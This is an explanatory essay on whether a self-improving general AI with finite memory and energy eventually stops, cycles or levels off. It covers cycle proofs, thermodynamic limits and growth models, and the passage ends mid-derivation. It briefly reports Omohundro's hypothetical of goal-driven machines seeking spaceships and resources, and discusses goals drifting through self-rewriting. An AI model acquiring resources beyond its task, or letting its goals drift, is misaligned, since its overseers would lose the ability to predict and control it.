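# Does a self-improving general AI with finite resources and unlimited time settle into predictable behaviour?

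## The question and the terms it needs

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself and so becomes better at making further improvements. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly in connection with general AI, meaning a system that can handle roughly the range of intellectual work that people can. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, places the threshold for general AI at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Much of the discussion concerns whether self-improvement can start at all and how fast it would run. A less familiar question is what happens in the long run. Suppose a general AI can rewrite any part of itself, has only finite memory, energy and matter, and faces no time limit. What does it end up doing, and could anyone know that in advance?

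Whether such a system "settles down" could mean several things, and the answer might be yes for some and no for others. The system might eventually stop changing, or it might stop improving even if it keeps changing. Two AIs from different laboratories might end up as the same program, or at least act alike. There are also the questions of whether the original goals survive all the rewriting and whether an outside observer could forecast any of these outcomes.

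### Where the question came from

The usual starting point is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument gives a reason to expect the first improvement, but not to expect that improvements will continue forever or lead to a particular outcome.

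In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) later asked of self-improving systems, "But will their behavior be predictable?" He answered that self-improvement narrows the possibilities, because it pushes systems towards the rational decision-maker of economic theory. This would hold even though a person who understands today's version of a system may not understand the version it turns itself into. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, went further and proposed that all such systems would converge on the same software architecture, whatever design they started from. Omohundro could be right and Yampolskiy wrong, because many quite different programs could make decisions that economists would call rational.

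Since then the subject has become less remote. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic attributed 80% of its merged code to its own model, Claude, in May 2026. It also describes a report commissioned by Anthropic, in which METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the company's benchmark scores rose in one year by about as much as they previously would have in two. METR also estimated how much of this rise was due to AI help, but with substantial uncertainty. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who says that AI systems there now run most of the work of training experimental models, though people still direct the experiments.

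### Modifying, improving, and improving at improving

Yampolskiy's 2015 paper separates three things that a program might do to itself. Self-modification only means that the program changes its own code. Some computer viruses do this to escape detection software. Their code looks different each time, but the algorithm is the same and works no better. Self-improvement raises performance. For example, a genetic algorithm, which imitates evolution by breeding and selecting candidate solutions, can tune software against a fixed measure of success. The gains tend to start large and then shrink, and the tuning procedure itself usually stays the same.

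Recursive self-improvement changes that procedure too, so the system "gets better at getting better", in Yampolskiy's phrase. Each version the system produces by changing itself, called a successor, is better than its predecessor at designing the next one.

Adding hardware does not count on this definition. A system that buys more memory of a type it already has will probably run better, but it has not become a better designer, whereas one that engineers a faster kind of memory has. The distinction is somewhat blurry in practice, since a system with more memory could test more designs per day. But it matters a good deal when resources are fixed, because every gain then has to come from better use of what the system already has.

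The definition at the top of this section leaves open whether recursive self-improvement levels off. Yampolskiy makes a stronger claim, writing that a truly recursive system is "theorized not to be subject to diminishing returns" and would keep making larger and larger improvements. If that were part of the definition, a system that levelled off would not qualify, and the question would be settled by definition. Elsewhere in the same paper, he allows that some upper bound may restrict any such system to a finite number of significant rewrites.

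The term "self-improvement" is now used even more loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds it applied to a model revising a single answer, to training on a model's own outputs, to agents that rewrite their own code, and to systems that carry out AI research. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes local improvement, which disappears when the task ends, from persistent adaptation, which carries over to later tasks, and from recursive development. Only recursive development, which changes the procedures for producing and approving future changes, matches the strict sense.

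Genewein and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any process in which AI speeds up the research that leads to better AI. The improving "self" then includes a company, its staff and its chip suppliers. The long-run behaviour of a whole industry is a much messier subject than that of one program on one machine, and results about the program don't automatically apply to the industry.

### Agents, policies and utility functions

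An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does next, given what it has observed. A thermostat is a very simple agent, with a policy such as switching the heating on below 19 degrees. A chess program's policy is a much more complicated rule for choosing a move in each situation. Two programs can be written differently and still implement the same policy.

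A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, so that an agent's goals can be stated as making that number large. Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* gives the example of a chess program whose utility for a possible future is the total number of games it wins in that future. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies the utility of each by the probability it assigns to that outcome, then adds the results to get the expected utility. A plan with an even chance of ten wins or none has an expected utility of five, so the agent prefers it to a plan that guarantees four.

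The utility function represents the agent's goal, and a separate set of probabilities represents its beliefs about the world. The agent's policy follows from both, and from the computing power it has for choosing actions. The separation matters for a system that rewrites itself, because a rewrite could improve the beliefs or speed up the choosing without changing the goal, or it could change the goal itself. Real AI systems need not contain anything that corresponds neatly to a utility function, and Omohundro's argument is partly about whether self-improvement would tend to give them one.

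### Three kinds of limit, and a clock that never stops

"Finite resources" means a fixed limit on memory, energy and matter, whether the system holds them from the start or has to acquire them. This definition covers three quite different situations.

The simplest case is a sealed machine, which is a computer with a fixed amount of memory, a power supply that never fails, and no way to add parts. It can run for any number of steps, but its memory has a finite number of possible arrangements.

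A system with a finite stock of usable energy is in a worse position. Physicists call energy that can do useful work free energy, and computing consumes it. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ costs at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of energy, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, so a stock of energy $E$ pays for at most

$$N = \frac{E}{k_B T \ln 2}$$

erasures. One kilowatt-hour at room temperature would cover about $10^{27}$ of them, which is a very large number, but not an unlimited one. There is a partial way around this. Omohundro points out that a reversible computation, one whose steps could all run backwards, can in principle avoid the cost. But a system with finite memory that keeps taking in new information has to erase something sooner or later. In the end it runs down, and the interesting part is what it does beforehand.

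The remaining case is a system that starts with few resources and can acquire more. It might build more computers, then power stations, then, if it is capable enough, machinery in space. Physics limits this growth, but the limit is remote. Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated how many bits the universe can register and how many elementary operations it could have performed since it began. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* uses Lloyd's work to give an upper bound of roughly $10^{120}$ bits on the information processed by all the matter in the universe so far.

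Waiting longer does not remove this limit. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, which carries distant matter permanently out of reach. If the acceleration continues, there is "access to only a finite volume, even after an infinite time", as *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) summarises the result. The result comes from Krauss and Starkman's *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), which derives a limit on the total information that anyone could ever process in such a universe.

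So unlimited time is an idealisation. Parts wear out, power supplies fail, and on Krauss and Starkman's argument even a civilisation that managed its energy perfectly would have a finite lifetime. Only the sealed machine can run forever, and only because it is defined as having a power supply that no real machine has. The idealisation is still useful because it allows clean proofs about what must happen eventually. But these proofs often don't show whether "eventually" means within a second or long after the last star has burned out.

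### Four things "convergence" can mean

*State convergence* means that the system stops changing or enters a repeating cycle of states. A six-digit mileage counter, for example, returns to 000000 after 999999 and repeats the same sequence.

*Capability convergence* means that performance approaches a ceiling and the gains from further changes shrink towards zero. Yampolskiy's example is a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. (The figures are illustrative, not measurements.)

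*Design convergence* means that systems that started differently end with the same program or the same kind of decision procedure. Suppose two programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, one counting up and the other counting down. If each keeps searching for a faster method, both may well arrive at the formula $n(n+1)/2$.

*Behavioural convergence* means that systems with different goals end up acting alike in some respect, such as gathering resources. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro imagined a programmer who builds a chess machine and finds that it tries to get a spaceship, because most matter and energy is in space. A theorem-proving machine might try to get one for the same reason.

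A system can satisfy one of these without satisfying another. Suppose a system takes a chess test and a poker test in turn, and always adopts whichever version of itself did best on the latest test. It could switch between a chess specialist and a poker specialist forever, so that its states repeat but its skill at either game never levels off. A system's skill can also level off without its states repeating. Checkers has been solved, so a program that plays it perfectly cannot improve. If that program also shuffles its stored tables according to coin tosses from outside, its states may never settle into a repeating cycle, even though its play stays perfect.

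Equally capable agents can have different designs. One perfect checkers player could look up every position in a table, while another works out each position as it arises. Two agents might also share a decision procedure, both choosing whatever maximises expected utility, yet behave in opposite ways. An agent that values chess wins has a use for more electricity, while one that values low electricity consumption may switch itself off. Conversely, the chess machine and the theorem-prover could both try to acquire spaceships while sharing almost no code.

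### What it would mean to predict the outcome

Convergence also differs from predictability. A machine may be certain to end up in a cycle even though nobody can tell which one without running it. Conversely, a counter with unlimited room for digits never repeats, but anyone can predict what it will show after a billion steps.

A forecast of an intelligent system can cover its exact actions or its broad tendencies. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, illustrates the difference with a ride to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict whether the friend driving will turn left or right at any given junction, but can be confident that the car will reach the airport. Similarly, a weak chess player cannot predict the former world champion Garry Kasparov's next move against an ordinary grandmaster, but still expects Kasparov to win.

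Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that people cannot predict exactly what a system smarter than they are will do, even if they know its final goals. He doesn't claim that everything about such a system is unpredictable. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could not foresee its individual moves, but they knew it would try to win. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that a superhuman AI's specific final goals are hard to predict, but that some tendencies that hold across most goals can be analysed.

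The airport forecast depends on the friend wanting to get the passenger there, being a competent planner, and knowing the city. None of that is likely to change during a half-hour drive. But a system that rewrites itself for an unlimited time could change its goal, and a forecast based on the original goal would then be of little use.

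## Why a machine with finite memory must stop or repeat itself

State convergence is the only kind of convergence with a short and complete proof. The proof assumes that the machine is sealed, so nothing outside affects it, and deterministic, so its present state fixes its next state. Any such machine with finite memory must eventually halt or enter a cycle, however it rewrites itself. This is less informative about a self-improving AI than it sounds, because reaching either outcome can take extremely long and the proof doesn't show what the machine will do in the cycle.

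### The proof

A machine's state is the full contents of its memory at one moment. Memory here includes everything that affects what the machine does next, such as the disk, the processor's registers, any internal clock and the record of which instruction comes next. If all this adds up to $n$ bits, the machine has $2^n$ possible states.

Because the machine is deterministic and closed, each state has exactly one next state, given by a rule $f$. A machine that starts in state $s_0$ then passes through $s_1 = f(s_0)$, $s_2 = f(s_1)$ and so on. After $2^n$ steps it has occupied $2^n + 1$ states, counting the first. Only $2^n$ different states exist, so it must have occupied at least one of them twice, say at steps $i$ and $j$, with $i$ earlier. Since $s_i = s_j$, we have $s_{i+1} = f(s_i) = f(s_j) = s_{j+1}$, and the same goes for every later step. From step $j$ on, the machine endlessly repeats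 what it did between steps $i$ and $j$.

*Mapping the Discrete Logarithm* (Cloutier and Holden, 2006) calls the steps before the cycle the tail. A machine that halts has a cycle of length one, since its final state leads only to itself.

### Why self-modification doesn't help

A machine that rewrites its own program must still stop or repeat itself, because the program is stored in memory and is therefore part of the state. Rewriting it changes the state but leaves the rule $f$ the same. The hardware determines $f$ by fetching the next instruction and carrying it out, whatever that instruction is. If the hardware can also be reconfigured, its configuration is part of the state too.

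W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, argued in 1962 that this holds for any system whose rule of change seems to depend on its state. As *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* summarises his argument, such a system has "a different, unchanging rule than you first thought".

A three-bit machine is small enough to follow by hand. One bit selects program A or program B, and the other two store a number from 0 to 3. Program A adds one at each step until the number is 3, then uses the next step to replace itself with program B. Program B subtracts one at each step and goes from 0 back to 3.

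| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B |
| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The machine rewrites itself once and never undoes the change, but at step 8 it returns to the state it was in at step 4, so it has a tail of four steps and a cycle of four. A table with eight rows, one for each state, would describe everything it can ever do, including the rewrite.

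The proof also limits how long a closed machine can keep improving. Suppose it rewrites its program only when the new version scores higher on a fixed test, and the score depends only on the program. Then it cannot rewrite itself during the cycle, because each rewrite would raise the score, but the score must return to its starting value when the cycle repeats. So the machine rewrites itself a finite number of times and keeps the last version forever, although its data may go on changing. A closed machine that never stops rewriting itself must sometimes adopt a version that scores no higher than the one before.

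### How long the first repeat takes

A machine with 40 bits of memory has $2^{40}$ states, or about 1.1 trillion. At a billion steps a second, it must stop or repeat a state within about 18 minutes. A simple counter takes that long because it goes through every state before repeating.

Most rules would repeat much sooner. One way to define a typical rule is to pick the next state for each state at random, once, and then leave the table fixed. After $k$ steps without a repeat, the next step has about a $k$ in $2^n$ chance of hitting a state that the machine has already visited. These chances add up to roughly $k^2/2^{n+1}$, which becomes substantial once $k$ is near the square root of the number of states. (The same arithmetic explains why two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday.) Flajolet and Odlyzko (1990), in *Random Mapping Statistics*, analysed such random maps in detail.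 For a map with $N$ states, the expected number of steps before the first repeat is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi N}{2}}$$

of which half, on average, is tail and half is cycle. For the 40-bit machine this comes to about 1.3 million steps, which take just over a millisecond.

The answer is very different if the rule is reversible, meaning that no two states lead to the same next state. Then there is no tail, and the average cycle for a randomly chosen reversible rule contains about half of all the states. With 40 bits, a cycle of that length takes about nine minutes.

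The formula can be badly wrong for real rules, which aren't random. Cloutier and Holden tested a family of maps used in cryptography, each with 100,042 states. A random map of that size should have an average cycle of about 198 steps. The observed average over the whole family was about 25,089 steps, because half of the maps were reversible. A self-improving AI would also be a highly structured program, so the random-map figure is not a reliable forecast of its cycle length.

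Still, a designer can sometimes rule out short cycles without knowing which cycle a machine will follow. Bob Jenkins designed a random number generator with 128 bits of state and a reversible rule. He ran it from each of its roughly 4 billion permitted starting points, for about a million outputs each, and found no short cycles. *Random Invertible Mapping Statistics* estimates the odds against his finding one at about 75 thousand billion billion to one.

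Each extra bit of memory doubles the worst case, which soon becomes too long to matter in practice. With 300 bits, enough for about 38 characters of plain text, the worst case is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ steps, or more than $10^{73}$ years at a billion steps a second. Even the random-map estimate is about $6 \times 10^{28}$ years, while the universe is only about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years old. A million bits is tiny for a modern computer, but the number of possible states has about 300,000 digits.

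The proof sets only an upper limit on how long a machine can run before repeating itself, so even a large machine may repeat early. A powerful computer that finishes its work and sits in an idle loop, for example, may reach its cycle within seconds.

### Adding noise

Physical memory is not perfectly deterministic, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit. With noise of this kind, the present state fixes only the probability of each possible next state. If those probabilities depend on nothing except the present state, the machine is what mathematicians call a finite Markov chain. (A program that makes "random" choices with its own number generator doesn't qualify, because the generator is part of the state and the machine as a whole is still deterministic.)

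A noisy machine ends up in a closed class, a set of states that it can never leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. It need not settle into a cycle there. A permanent shutdown is a closed class with one state.

From every state, some sequence of possible steps leads to a closed class. Because there are only finitely many states, there is a number of steps $m$ and a probability $p > 0$ such that the machine, from any state, has at least a chance $p$ of entering a closed class within $m$ steps. The chance that it is still outside after $km$ steps is therefore at most $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. If there are several closed classes, chance may decide which one the machine enters. For example, one of two identical self-improving machines might accidentally delete its ability to edit itself while the other keeps it.

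Now suppose that at every step noise has some small chance of flipping any combination of bits, so the machine can move from any state to any other. Then there is only one closed class, and the starting state stops mattering in the long run. To show this, run two copies of the machine from different starting states. From any state, each copy has at least some probability $\delta$ above zero of landing on all zeros at the next step. If their noise is independent, both do so together with probability at least $\delta^2$. Once they meet, let the same noise act on both, which keeps them identical forever without changing either copy's own probabilities. The chance that they haven't met after $t$ steps is at most $(1-\delta^2)^t$, so they almost certainly meet eventually, and from then on they spend the same share of their time in each state.

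These shares make up the stationary distribution. If $P(s,s')$ is the probability of going from state $s$ to state $s'$, the shares $\pi$ satisfy

$$\pi(s') = \sum_s \pi(s)\,P(s,s')$$

For example, suppose a system switches at random between two versions of itself, A and B. Each day, A has a 10% chance of turning into B, and B has a 30% chance of turning back into A. In the long run the system spends 75% of its days as A, because at that share the switches in each direction balance ($0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.25 \times 0.3$). After ten days, the probability that it is A is about 75.2% if it started as A and 74.5% if it started as B.

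With more memory, the effect of the starting state can take far longer to fade. If each of 40 bits flips independently with a chance of one in a million per step, the guaranteed $\delta$ is only $10^{-240}$. The effect may fade much sooner than this bound suggests, but engineers use error correction to make it last. Noise can also flip any bits that store the system's goal, so it is one way the goal could change.

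### Machines that take in outside information

An open machine can avoid cycles. For example, a machine with a single bit of memory could copy the binary digits of π, one after another, from an outside source. It has only two states, but its sequence of states never becomes periodic because π is irrational. The machine could not produce this sequence without an endless supply of new information from outside.

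For an open machine, the theorem applies only to the machine and its environment together, and only if that combined system is finite, closed and deterministic. A 40-bit machine connected to a 260-bit environment is a 300-bit system, so the latest time for a repeat rises from 18 minutes to more than $10^{73}$ years. A system that keeps acquiring memory keeps raising $n$, so the theorem applies only if its total memory has a final limit.

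Physics gives some reason to expect such a ceiling. A result due to the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, which Lloyd uses in *Computational capacity of the universe*, limits the information in a region of radius $R$ that contains energy $E$ to

$$I \le \frac{2\pi E R}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $c$ is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, counting all of its mass as energy, this is about $10^{42}$ bits. Black holes reach the limit, but ordinary matter falls well short of it. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could register about $10^{31}$ bits and perform about $5 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second. It would also be at about a billion degrees and "looks like a small piece of the Big Bang".

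A bounded region with bounded energy therefore has finitely many distinguishable states, though a number like 2 to the power $10^{31}$ is hard to take seriously as a waiting time. Even at Lloyd's maximum speed, and counting each operation as a step, a mere 300-bit counter would need about $10^{32}$ years to finish. (An isolated quantum system of finite size also returns only approximately to its earlier states, although the approximation can be as close as one likes.)

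### The price of never going back

Repetition is linked to energy use. In the three-bit machine, the states "program A, number 3" and "program B, number 0" both lead to "program B, number 3". After that step, nothing in the machine's memory shows which of the two states it came from. The machine has erased that information, which uses energy according to Landauer's principle.

A reversible machine could in principle avoid this energy use, but it has no tail, so its starting state lies on the cycle. If the machine is closed, it must eventually return to exactly that state, with its original program restored and every improvement undone. Any closed deterministic machine that abandons its first version for good must therefore erase some information. Its behaviour over unlimited time depends a lot on how much it can erase with a finite store of energy.

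### Dyson's case for endless thought

In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) argued that a finite store of energy could support thought forever. He was writing about the future of life, including computer-based life, in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. His main assumption was that a mind depends on structure rather than any particular material, and that an exact copy adapted to a lower temperature would have the same experiences, only more slowly.

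On this assumption, the speed of thought is proportional to the temperature $T$, and the power it uses to $T^2$. Halving the temperature halves the speed but cuts the power to a quarter, so each thought uses half as much energy. A civilisation that cooled steadily could therefore have more and more thoughts for each unit of energy.

The difficulty is waste heat. As an object cools, the most heat it can radiate falls as $T^3$, faster than the heat produced by thinking. Below some temperature, a continuously active mind would produce heat faster than it could get rid of it. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the civilisation thinks for only part of the time and keeps radiating heat while it sleeps.

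In Dyson's example, both the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake fall in proportion to $t^{-3/8}$, where $t$ is the age of the universe. The rate of thinking, averaged over waking and sleeping, is then proportional to $t^{-3/4}$, and the average power to $t^{-9/8}$. Over all future time, this adds up to an infinite amount of thought but a finite amount of energy. For a society as complex as present-day humanity, Dyson put the total energy at about what the Sun radiates in eight hours. The thinking would get very slow, though. The total amount of thought grows only as $t^{1/4}$, so it doubles each time the universe becomes sixteen times older.

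Dyson also saw that memory was a problem as well as energy. Digital memory made from a fixed number of atoms has a fixed capacity, and he wrote that "to be immortal with a finite memory is highly unsatisfactory", since each new experience would eventually have to displace an old one. He proposed analog memory instead. For example, a civilisation could store information in the angle between two stars and measure that angle to more and more digits as the universe expanded. The capacity would grow only as the logarithm of time, but it would have no upper limit, so the repetition proof would not apply.

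### Krauss and Starkman's reply

Dyson wrote before astronomers found evidence, in the late 1990s, that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, showed that the hibernation plan fails if the acceleration is due to a cosmological constant, which is a fixed energy density of empty space. The background temperature of such a universe never falls below about $3 \times 10^{-30}$ degrees above absolute zero, and cooling anything below that temperature takes energy. The energy needed for each thought therefore stops falling, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

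Krauss and Starkman also argued that the hibernation plan would fail in any universe that expands forever. A hibernating civilisation needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy, and if it consists of finitely many particles it will eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it. Reversible computation might allow infinitely many steps on finite energy, but a civilisation with finite information could perform only finitely many distinct computations. They call the result "eternal reshuffling of the same data", which is the cycle from the repetition proof in a physical setting.

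Their later paper, *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculates a limit for a universe whose expansion is accelerating. They imagine a shell of self-replicating machines that spreads out at nearly the speed of light, converts matter to radiation and beams it home. Only part of this energy ever returns, and the expansion weakens it on the way. The total received is about $3.5 \times 10^{67}$ joules. Dividing this by the minimum energy needed to process one bit at the background temperature gives about $1.35 \times 10^{120}$ bits that anyone could ever process at one location.

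That is roughly $2^{399}$. If each step of a computation uses at least the energy needed to process one bit, no machine with 400 bits (50 bytes) of memory could go through all of its states. A larger machine can still halt or fall into a short cycle, but in the worst case it would run out of energy before reaching the repeat that the proof guarantees.

The dispute is not fully settled. According to Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson later showed that the core of his argument survives if the computers are analog rather than digital. Vidal also notes that Dyson's scenario fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Krauss and Starkman therefore have the stronger case under the standard assumption of a cosmological constant. Their more general claim, about every possible expanding universe, is less secure because it depends on further assumptions about what machines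 could be built. Either way there is plenty of time, since they estimate that the available energy could sustain beings with metabolisms like ours for more than $10^{50}$ years.

### What gets repeated

The proof of repetition depends only on the number of states, so it applies equally to a thermostat and a superhuman AI. It doesn't show whether the system proves theorems or does nothing during the cycle.

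The theorem doesn't determine whether a machine stops or which states it repeats, as the three-bit machine shows. Its table has eight rows, and the row for "program B, number 0" sends it back to 3. If that row led to itself instead, the machine would halt. If it led to "program A, number 0", the machine would restore its original program and alternate between the two programs forever. All three versions satisfy the theorem and behave identically for the first seven steps. Anyone can read the outcome from a table this small, but that isn't practical for a large machine.

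The cycle may also be the least important part of the machine's history. A self-improving system could spend $10^{50}$ years in its tail, the stretch before any state repeats, doing everything anyone would want to predict, and then halt.

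## How capability grows and levels off under fixed resources

A large machine's capability may stop rising long before the machine repeats a state. How soon it stops rising depends on how much each improvement helps the machine find the next one, and on how much harder the next one is to find. Economists model this kind of feedback with equations that several researchers have adapted to AI.

### The basic growth equation

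Let $A$ be the efficiency of an AI's software, meaning how much research it does with each unit of computing power, and let $C$ be the amount of computing power it has. The total research labour is then $CA$. One common model, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out before criticising it, is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,(CA)^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

The left side is the rate of improvement, and the constant $\delta$ measures how productive research labour is. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, doubling the labour gives only about 1.6 times the progress. The exponent $\beta$ accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. With labour held fixed, each doubling of $A$ divides the percentage growth rate by $2^\beta$.

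If $C$ is fixed, collecting the powers of $A$ gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{r}, \qquad r = 1+\lambda-\beta$$

So $r$ is above 1 when the extra labour from each gain outweighs the extra difficulty, and below 1 when it doesn't. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these times:

| $r$ | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
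|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

Growth is exponential when $r = 1$. When $r = 1.5$, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 3.4 years. In general, for $r > 1$ and a starting efficiency $A_0$, the model diverges at time

$$t^* = \frac{A_0^{1-r}}{\delta C^{\lambda}(r-1)}$$

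More computing power brings this date closer but has no effect on whether there is one.

*Why AI may not foom* reaches a similar dividing line without calculus. It sorts possible improvements into tiers, each doubling the quality of the software. If each tier takes twice as much work as the last, the doubling time stays the same. If the work tends to more than double, growth is slower than exponential.

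In every row of the table, $A$ grows without limit, even when $r = 0$ and its percentage growth rate fades. But a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the highest score on any fixed measure. The equation can therefore describe growth only before this limit matters. Ord similarly interprets the infinity at $t^*$ as a sign that the model must fail before that date.

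### Returns on reinvested improvement

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the size of these returns as the central open question about self-improvement. He introduces it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The key number for a reactor is $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to through fission. If $k$ is below 1, a single neutron leads to a total of

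$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

neutrons, counting itself, and then the chain dies out. With $k = 0.9$ the total is ten. In Fermi's reactor $k$ reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

For AI, Yudkowsky calls the case $k < 1$ an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for a fizzle is that many search problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts in work $w$ gains roughly $\log(w)$. Adding that gain to the original work and repeating the process then makes almost no difference. With $w = 1000$, the first gain is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and the third is only about 0.000007 higher than the second.

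If $k$ is slightly above 1, AI would grow roughly as the world economy has, only faster. If $k$ is well above 1, the result is Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence against the fizzle, since it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison greatly oversimplified. Even if it holds, it covers brains only up to the human level, and returns could be high there and still fall sharply near the best design a given machine can run.

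### How long each round takes

Fermi's reactor was controllable because about 0.6% of its neutrons were released late, as fission products broke down further. Without these late neutrons, $k$ would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a $k$ of 1.0006, the reaction level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it actually did at the same $k$.

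Ord argues that models of self-improvement have neglected this delay, which he calls the generation time. A differential equation such as the one above treats each gain as feeding back instantly. In reality, an AI has to design, build and test a successor before the successor can do any research. Let $A_n$ be capability after $n$ rounds and $T_n$ the length of round $n$. Ord shows that capability diverges in finite time only if both of these hold:

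- the times $T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$ add up to a finite total
- $A_n$ grows without limit

The proof has two cases. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total gain by then is finite. If $A_n$ has a limit, even infinitely many rounds won't exceed that limit.

Ord takes an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and so double their own speed. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose that no round can take less than a day. The first ten rounds still take just under four years, but after that the speed doubles once a day. This is extremely fast exponential growth, but the speed never becomes infinite.

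Capability can grow faster than exponentially without becoming infinite in finite time. If capability $A$ starts at 2 and each round adds $A^2$, it goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, but if the rounds have constant length, it is still finite on every date. Ord concludes that this kind of growth is the normal result once rounds take time, although it looks like a rare special case in the differential equations.

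A system with fixed resources meets neither of his conditions. Physical limits on operations per second set a minimum for $T_n$, and the best program that fits in memory sets a maximum for $A_n$.

### Two ways to put resources into the model

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) models computing power, data, energy and capital with a separate equation for each. Capability helps to acquire all four, and they in turn raise capability. If the rate of improvement is at least $aI^p$, where $I$ is capability, $a$ is a positive constant and $p$ is above 1, capability diverges in finite time. If $p$ is at most 1 and the multiplier $a$ stays bounded, capability can't diverge in finite time. Growing resources can raise the multiplier, so a system that is still acquiring them may escape a limit that would hold if its resources were fixed.

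Jafari and colleagues also turn limits on power, cooling and memory bandwidth into a maximum rate of improvement, $M$. Capability at time $t$ is then at most $I_0 + Mt$, where $I_0$ is its starting value. This bound prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time, but the bound itself keeps rising as time passes. A finite stock of energy sets a fixed limit. If each unit of capability takes at least $\varepsilon$ joules, a stock of $E$ joules can produce at most $E/\varepsilon$ units, however long the system runs.

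Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates resources from feedback instead. His counterpart to Yudkowsky's $k$ is

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

In this formula, $a$ instead means the proportional boost to later research from one more unit of capability. $\chi$ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing and deployment, and $\sigma$ is the proportional loss of research productivity because the remaining improvements are harder. When $R$ is above 1, small gains lead to larger ones. Computing power is absent from the formula because, in Burtsev's basic model, more of it speeds up the feedback and the growing difficulty equally. It separately caps the level of capability that anyone can run.

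Burtsev then supposes that research within a given approach has a limit $X$, and that difficulty rises as capability $x$ gets close to it, with $\sigma = b/(X-x)$ for some constant $b$. This makes

$$R = \frac{\chi a (X-x)}{b}$$

which falls to zero at the limit as long as $a$ stays bounded. A period of self-amplification must therefore end before the system gets there, though a lot can happen first. In Burtsev's scenarios $X$ is 1, general AI is at 0.5 and superintelligence is at 0.8. The strongest feedback he tries cuts the time between the last two from 72 years to less than six months, and leaves $X$ where it was.

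The length of the development cycle limits the speed here too. With $R = 2$ and a half-year cycle, a small gain can at most double every half-year, no matter how much computing power the developers add.

Limited computing power may stop growth well before $X$ does. In Burtsev's illustration, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as general AI. By the same formula, a system that only ever has eight times the computing power general AI needs would stop at about $x = 0.64$, whatever its $R$. These parameters are all assumptions, since nobody has measured them. Burtsev also stresses that a scientific breakthrough could raise $X$, but in a sealed machine $X$ can't keep rising forever, because the number of possible programs is finite.

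### The ceiling theorem

A much simpler argument needs no growth equation at all. Let $q_0$ be a system's quality at the start on some fixed measure, $q_n$ its quality after $n$ changes, and $g_n = q_n - q_{n-1}$ the gain from change number $n$. Suppose that the system never accepts a change that makes it worse, and that quality can't exceed $B$. When the gains are added up, all the values in between cancel, so

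$$g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n = q_n - q_0 \le B - q_0$$

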